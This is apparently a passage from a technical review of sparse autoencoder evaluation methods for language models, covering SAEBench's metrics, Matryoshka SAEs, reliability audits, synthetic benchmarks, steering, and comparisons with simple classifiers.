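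A random network has interpretable features because the text going into it already has structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists the few concepts present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few concepts active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear layers, but in small artificial examples Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such layers also preserved this kind of sparse structure, and possibly added to it. In the control, no word has a stable vector, so there is little for an SAE to recover.

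However, Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, features tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference, because a feature that responds to a single word is very easy to explain.

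Heap and colleagues did not run Anthropic's tests, but features of this kind would probably do well on them. If a feature is active only on the word "cornflower", Claude only has to find the sentence that contains the word. Sorting snippets between two randomly chosen single-word features is just as easy. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Anthropic's comparisons are less exposed to this problem because each ranks dictionaries trained on the same model, but a dictionary could still rank higher by having more single-word features.

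The fuzzing test also has problems. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. In 91.3% of the activating snippets, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that did the scoring reached 0.838. The models evidently didn't take full advantage of this shortcut, but a good score on such data does not prove that a judge used the explanation. Chen recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule alongside every score.

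The same advice makes sense for the contrastive eval. If the sentence with the concept tends to be longer, more features may be active only on that sentence, and always choosing the longer sentence would score above 50%.

A different kind of random baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features. In their most successful baseline, each decoder direction started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On an automated interpretability test where guessing would score 0.50, this baseline scored 0.88 and the normal SAE 0.90. Their baselines also scored close to the normal SAE on two practical tasks: classifying text from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and changing one fact in the model while leaving related facts alone (0.73 against 0.72).

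This test is less severe than it sounds, because the SAE still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have one of 0.6 to some meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which decides when each feature is active, was also free to learn, and interpretability scores depend only on when features are active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's directions instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Their results show that a good interpretability score is weak evidence that the decoder's directions are right, but they don't show that random features score as well as learned ones.

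## SAEBench and the move to practical tasks

Like Anthropic's researchers, others had trouble ranking the new SAE designs. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues cite the August notes as evidence that automated interpretability often fails to distinguish between designs. They use "automated interpretability" broadly, since Anthropic's tests have no written explanations. Their benchmark keeps an interpretability score but adds tasks that use the features, such as classifying text or removing knowledge from a model. They released a beta version on 10 December 2024 and the full version, with the paper, in March 2025.

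The team trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs. Four are the vanilla, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, and P-anneal changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it gets closer to L0. Matryoshka SAEs, the most recent design, have a different loss. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and a target L0 between 20 and 640. Each was trained on activations from a middle layer of an open language model, either Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. The team used the same 500 million tokens, in the same order, for every SAE.

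### The eight metrics

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well GPT-4o-mini predicts, from a written explanation, which snippets activate a feature |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one or a few features classify text |
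| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How far specific features take over the work of a general one |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | How much hazardous biology the model forgets without losing other knowledge |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far deleting features corrects a biased classifier |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's features leaves other concepts intact |
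| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact and leave related facts alone |

Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and feature absorption as diagnostics. Classifying text is a practical task, but nobody has to do it with a single feature. TPP is also best seen as a diagnostic, because nobody has a practical reason to damage a classifier.

Unlearning, SCR and RAVEL are closer to real uses. For unlearning, the researchers find features that activate on biology text but rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They count only settings where the model still answers over 99% of the unrelated questions it could answer before. For RAVEL, they copy feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

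SCR starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier can rely on gender instead of profession. The researchers zero out the features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 77%, and a classifier trained without the bias would reach 95%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

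### Sparse probing

1. The researchers take a yes-or-no question with labelled texts, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. They have 35 of these questions, which also cover product reviews, news topics, human languages and programming languages.
2. They run each text through the model and the SAE, and average each feature's activation over the tokens.
3. They pick the k features whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts.
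4. They train a simple classifier on those k features alone, using 4,000 texts, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 others.

The main sparse probing results use k = 1, which tests whether a single feature matches the concept. Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for a feature, whereas Anthropic's tests start from a feature and check whether its activity is predictable. Sparse probing can therefore reveal that a concept has no feature of its own, but it doesn't evaluate the many features that match none of the labelled concepts.

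### Feature absorption

Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can store that fact in the "short" feature and leave the general feature off.

This lowers the training loss. Suppose the model's activation on "short" is s + t, where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and the word's meaning. Two separate features reconstruct it exactly, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature with direction (s + t)/√2 and activation √2 also reconstructs it exactly, but with an L0 of 1 and a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", an exception that nobody would guess from the feature's examples. In Karvonen and colleagues' illustration, such a feature is active on 95% of S words and inactive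 on an arbitrary 5%.

They measure absorption as follows:

1. They train a classifier on the model's own activations to recognise each first letter. Its direction, p, stands in for the true direction.
2. They use sparse probing to find the SAE's main feature for the letter, or several if extra features clearly improve the result.
3. For each test word that the classifier gets right, they calculate how much each active feature contributes along p, which is its activation times the dot product of its direction with p.
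4. If the main features contribute less than the model's activation contains, and other features make up for it, the word's absorption score is the other features' share of the total.

If the main feature contributes 1 on "short" and the "short" feature contributes 3, the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The final score is the average over all the words the classifier gets right.

Absorption is one possible cause of the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured and that the sort eval cannot detect.

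### Targeted probe perturbation

TPP uses texts that belong to one of several classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researchers train a separate classifier to recognise each profession from the model's activations. They find the features that matter most to the dentist classifier, set them to zero, and measure how much accuracy each of the five classifiers loses. The score for dentists is the dentist classifier's loss minus the average loss of the other four. They repeat this for each profession and average the results. (The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, but higher scores are meant to be better.)

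With invented numbers, three SAEs might give these results when the researchers delete 20 features:

| How the SAE represents dentists | Dentist classifier loses | Others lose on average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a few features of their own | 30 points | 4 points | 0.26 |
| In features shared with other professions | 30 points | 25 points | 0.05 |
| Spread over hundreds of features | 4 points | 1 point | 0.03 |

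A low score can therefore mean either that the features mix concepts or that the concept is spread across too many features, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activations several times, each time using a larger part of its dictionary. Its loss is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only, and m might be 2,000, then 16,000, then the full 65,000. The version in SAEBench keeps L0 low with the BatchTopK rule, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

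This discourages absorption. The first 2,000 features have to reconstruct the activation for "short" by themselves, and they probably don't include a feature for that specific word. If the "starts with S" feature didn't activate, that reconstruction would lose the direction s completely. General features therefore tend to come early in the dictionary and to stay active when more specific ones are added. But the early features have to serve several reconstructions at once, which makes the full reconstruction slightly worse.

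For SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. On loss recovered, they ranked fifth of the seven designs when L0 was below 100. Vanilla SAEs were worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

Above an L0 of 200, however, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others, and vanilla SAEs in that range had the best single-feature probing scores of all. The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. The researchers suggest that a model this small may not represent professions and demographics well enough for the test to work.

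### Better reconstruction, worse separation

Anthropic's researchers had chosen their metrics partly by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, on the assumption that a lower loss means better features. In SAEBench, as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose together in every design, as Anthropic's researchers would have expected. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR scores fell in most. Anthropic's selection rule would probably have kept automated interpretability and rejected absorption, and so could have missed a problem that worsens with dictionary size.

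Karvonen and colleagues think the cause is feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Each narrow feature is easier to explain, so interpretability scores rise. But the general concept is spread over more features, so deleting a fixed number removes less of it. To check whether the fixed number was the whole problem, they deleted anywhere from 5 to 500 features, and most designs still did worse at the larger size. The larger SAEs may also have been less fully trained, since all sizes were trained on the same amount of text. However, absorption, SCR and TPP also got worse with size in Gemma Scope, a separate collection of SAEs with up to a million features.

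A lower loss is a poor sign of better features when it comes from a larger dictionary or a different design, but a reasonable one when it comes from longer training. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and vanilla SAEs at several points in training, and most metrics improved quickly over the first 50 million tokens and slowly after that.

### How reliable the scores are

Karvonen and colleagues list several limits of their work. The supervised metrics cover only concepts with good labels, which are a tiny fraction of what a language model represents, and some scores are noisy because there are so few of these concepts. Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning tests. Sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range, so they did little to distinguish between designs. The researchers also advise against combining the metrics into a single score, because the metrics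 have different scales and noise levels, and any weighting would reflect one user's priorities.

Training details can also reverse a result. In the beta version, vanilla SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues switched to Anthropic's April 2024 training recipe, vanilla SAEs had the most. They believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead features, which are never active.

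*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by SAEBench team member David Chanin, audits six of the benchmark's metrics and recommends that researchers stop using two of them, TPP and SCR. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 20 features deleted, the average TPP score was 0.045 and the standard deviation was 0.016. By his formula, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.06 to be distinguishable from noise, which is more than the average score itself. SCR is less noisy, but on artificial data with known true features, a perfect SAE scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

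Without TPP and SCR, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three metrics instead of five. RAVEL had low noise in Chanin's audit, which did not cover absorption. On sparse probing, Matryoshka SAEs are only "near best", according to the SAEBench website.

Chanin also shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each feature was still active on the same inputs but had another feature's direction. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Anthropic's two tests would not detect the shuffling either, because they give Claude information only about when a feature is active. A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour needs correct directions, which only tests that intervene on the model or a classifier can check.

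### Benchmarks with known true features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the directions belong to hierarchies, in which a specific direction (say, golden retriever) can be active only when a more general one (dog) is. They trained five SAE designs with only 4,096 features each, because real SAEs are probably also too small to hold everything a model represents.

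For each feature, the researchers calculated an F1 score, which combines its specificity and its sensitivity to the best-matching true direction. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average score, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, reconstructed best, but their features matched the true directions poorly. When the researchers packed the directions into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but their features got worse. This is stronger evidence than SAEBench's that better reconstruction can come with worse features, because the true directions are known here.

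Matryoshka SAEs did worse in Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic set-up, where they and other designs recovered under 10% of the true directions. The data there was much more crowded, with one active direction for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. The hierarchies in SynthSAEBench also suit the Matryoshka design, although it kept its lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied their depth. Nobody knows how crowded or hierarchical the concepts in a real language model are, so neither benchmark can show which design is best for one.

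### Contrasting stories without a judge

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) built *CE-Bench* to score interpretability without a language model as judge, because judges cost money and can give different answers each time. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories on 1,000 subjects. One pair has a story about a computer that solves every problem put to it and another about a useless device that can't add two numbers.

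Both the contrastive and independence scores use each feature's average activation over each story in a pair, which gives two lists, V₁ and V₂. The contrastive score is the largest difference between the lists for any one feature. The independence score is the largest amount by which any feature's total, V₁ + V₂, differs from its average over all pairs. The final score adds the two and subtracts a quarter of a sparsity term, which lowers the score of SAEs with many active features.

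On 48 SAEs, the result had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of one quarter to maximise agreement on those same SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. SAEs with a lower L0 often have higher interpretability scores, so part of the agreement comes from measuring sparsity.

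Like Anthropic's contrastive eval, CE-Bench compares features on contrasting texts, but it doesn't check whether a reader could have predicted which text would activate a feature. A large difference in activation raises the SAE's score even if the feature makes no sense to a reader. Gulko and colleagues reasonably suggest using CE-Bench alongside other metrics, as a filter during development that takes little compute. They didn't test Matryoshka SAEs, so their results don't show whether the design that did best on SAEBench's practical tasks would also do best on CE-Bench.

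### Whether interpretability predicts steering

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs (not Matryoshka) and six levels of sparsity, and scored their interpretability with SAEBench's method. A language model then gave each steered output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

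The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and disappeared at an L0 of 520 or more. Interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an SAE steers, at least for SAEs like these.

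Many features have little effect on the output, which could have hidden a stronger link between interpretability and steering. In a preprint, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, and average steering scores roughly doubled. Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from this selection (the correlation was −0.07, with an interval that included zero). But they measured the gain as a percentage of the SAE's original score, so an SAE that was already good at steering had to improve more in absolute terms to show the same gain. This result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

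### Whether SAEs beat simpler methods

All these comparisons are between SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with methods that don't use them in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations, either directly or through an SAE's features. They expected SAEs to help most when the data was poor, so they also ran the comparison with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

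To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the final result. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. For wrong labels and changed texts, where validation data would mislead the practitioner, they compared SAEs directly with logistic regression, and SAEs did worse. Overall, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets.

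An interpretable label can mislead. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). On French translations of the same texts, its AUC was 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase.

Supporters of SAEs can reply that SAEs are meant for more than classification. An SAE can bring up concepts that nobody thought to look for, while a supervised classifier needs someone to choose a concept and label examples. Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a baseline classifier finds only one broad direction, which an SAE can split into several features of different importance. They don't present their results as a case against SAEs in general. They add that even a model's true features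 might give only a small advantage at classification, so losing to a baseline doesn't prove that an SAE's features are wrong. In SynthSAEBench, however, supervised classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.97 against 0.88 for the best SAEs, and a perfect SAE would have scored 1, so at least in that setting, much of the gap comes from faults in the SAEs.

The reply is harder to test when the purpose is discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of human and AI-written text and found that one of the most useful features was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to a flaw in the data: the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. They later ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The flaw could therefore be found without an SAE, but by then they already knew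 what to look for.
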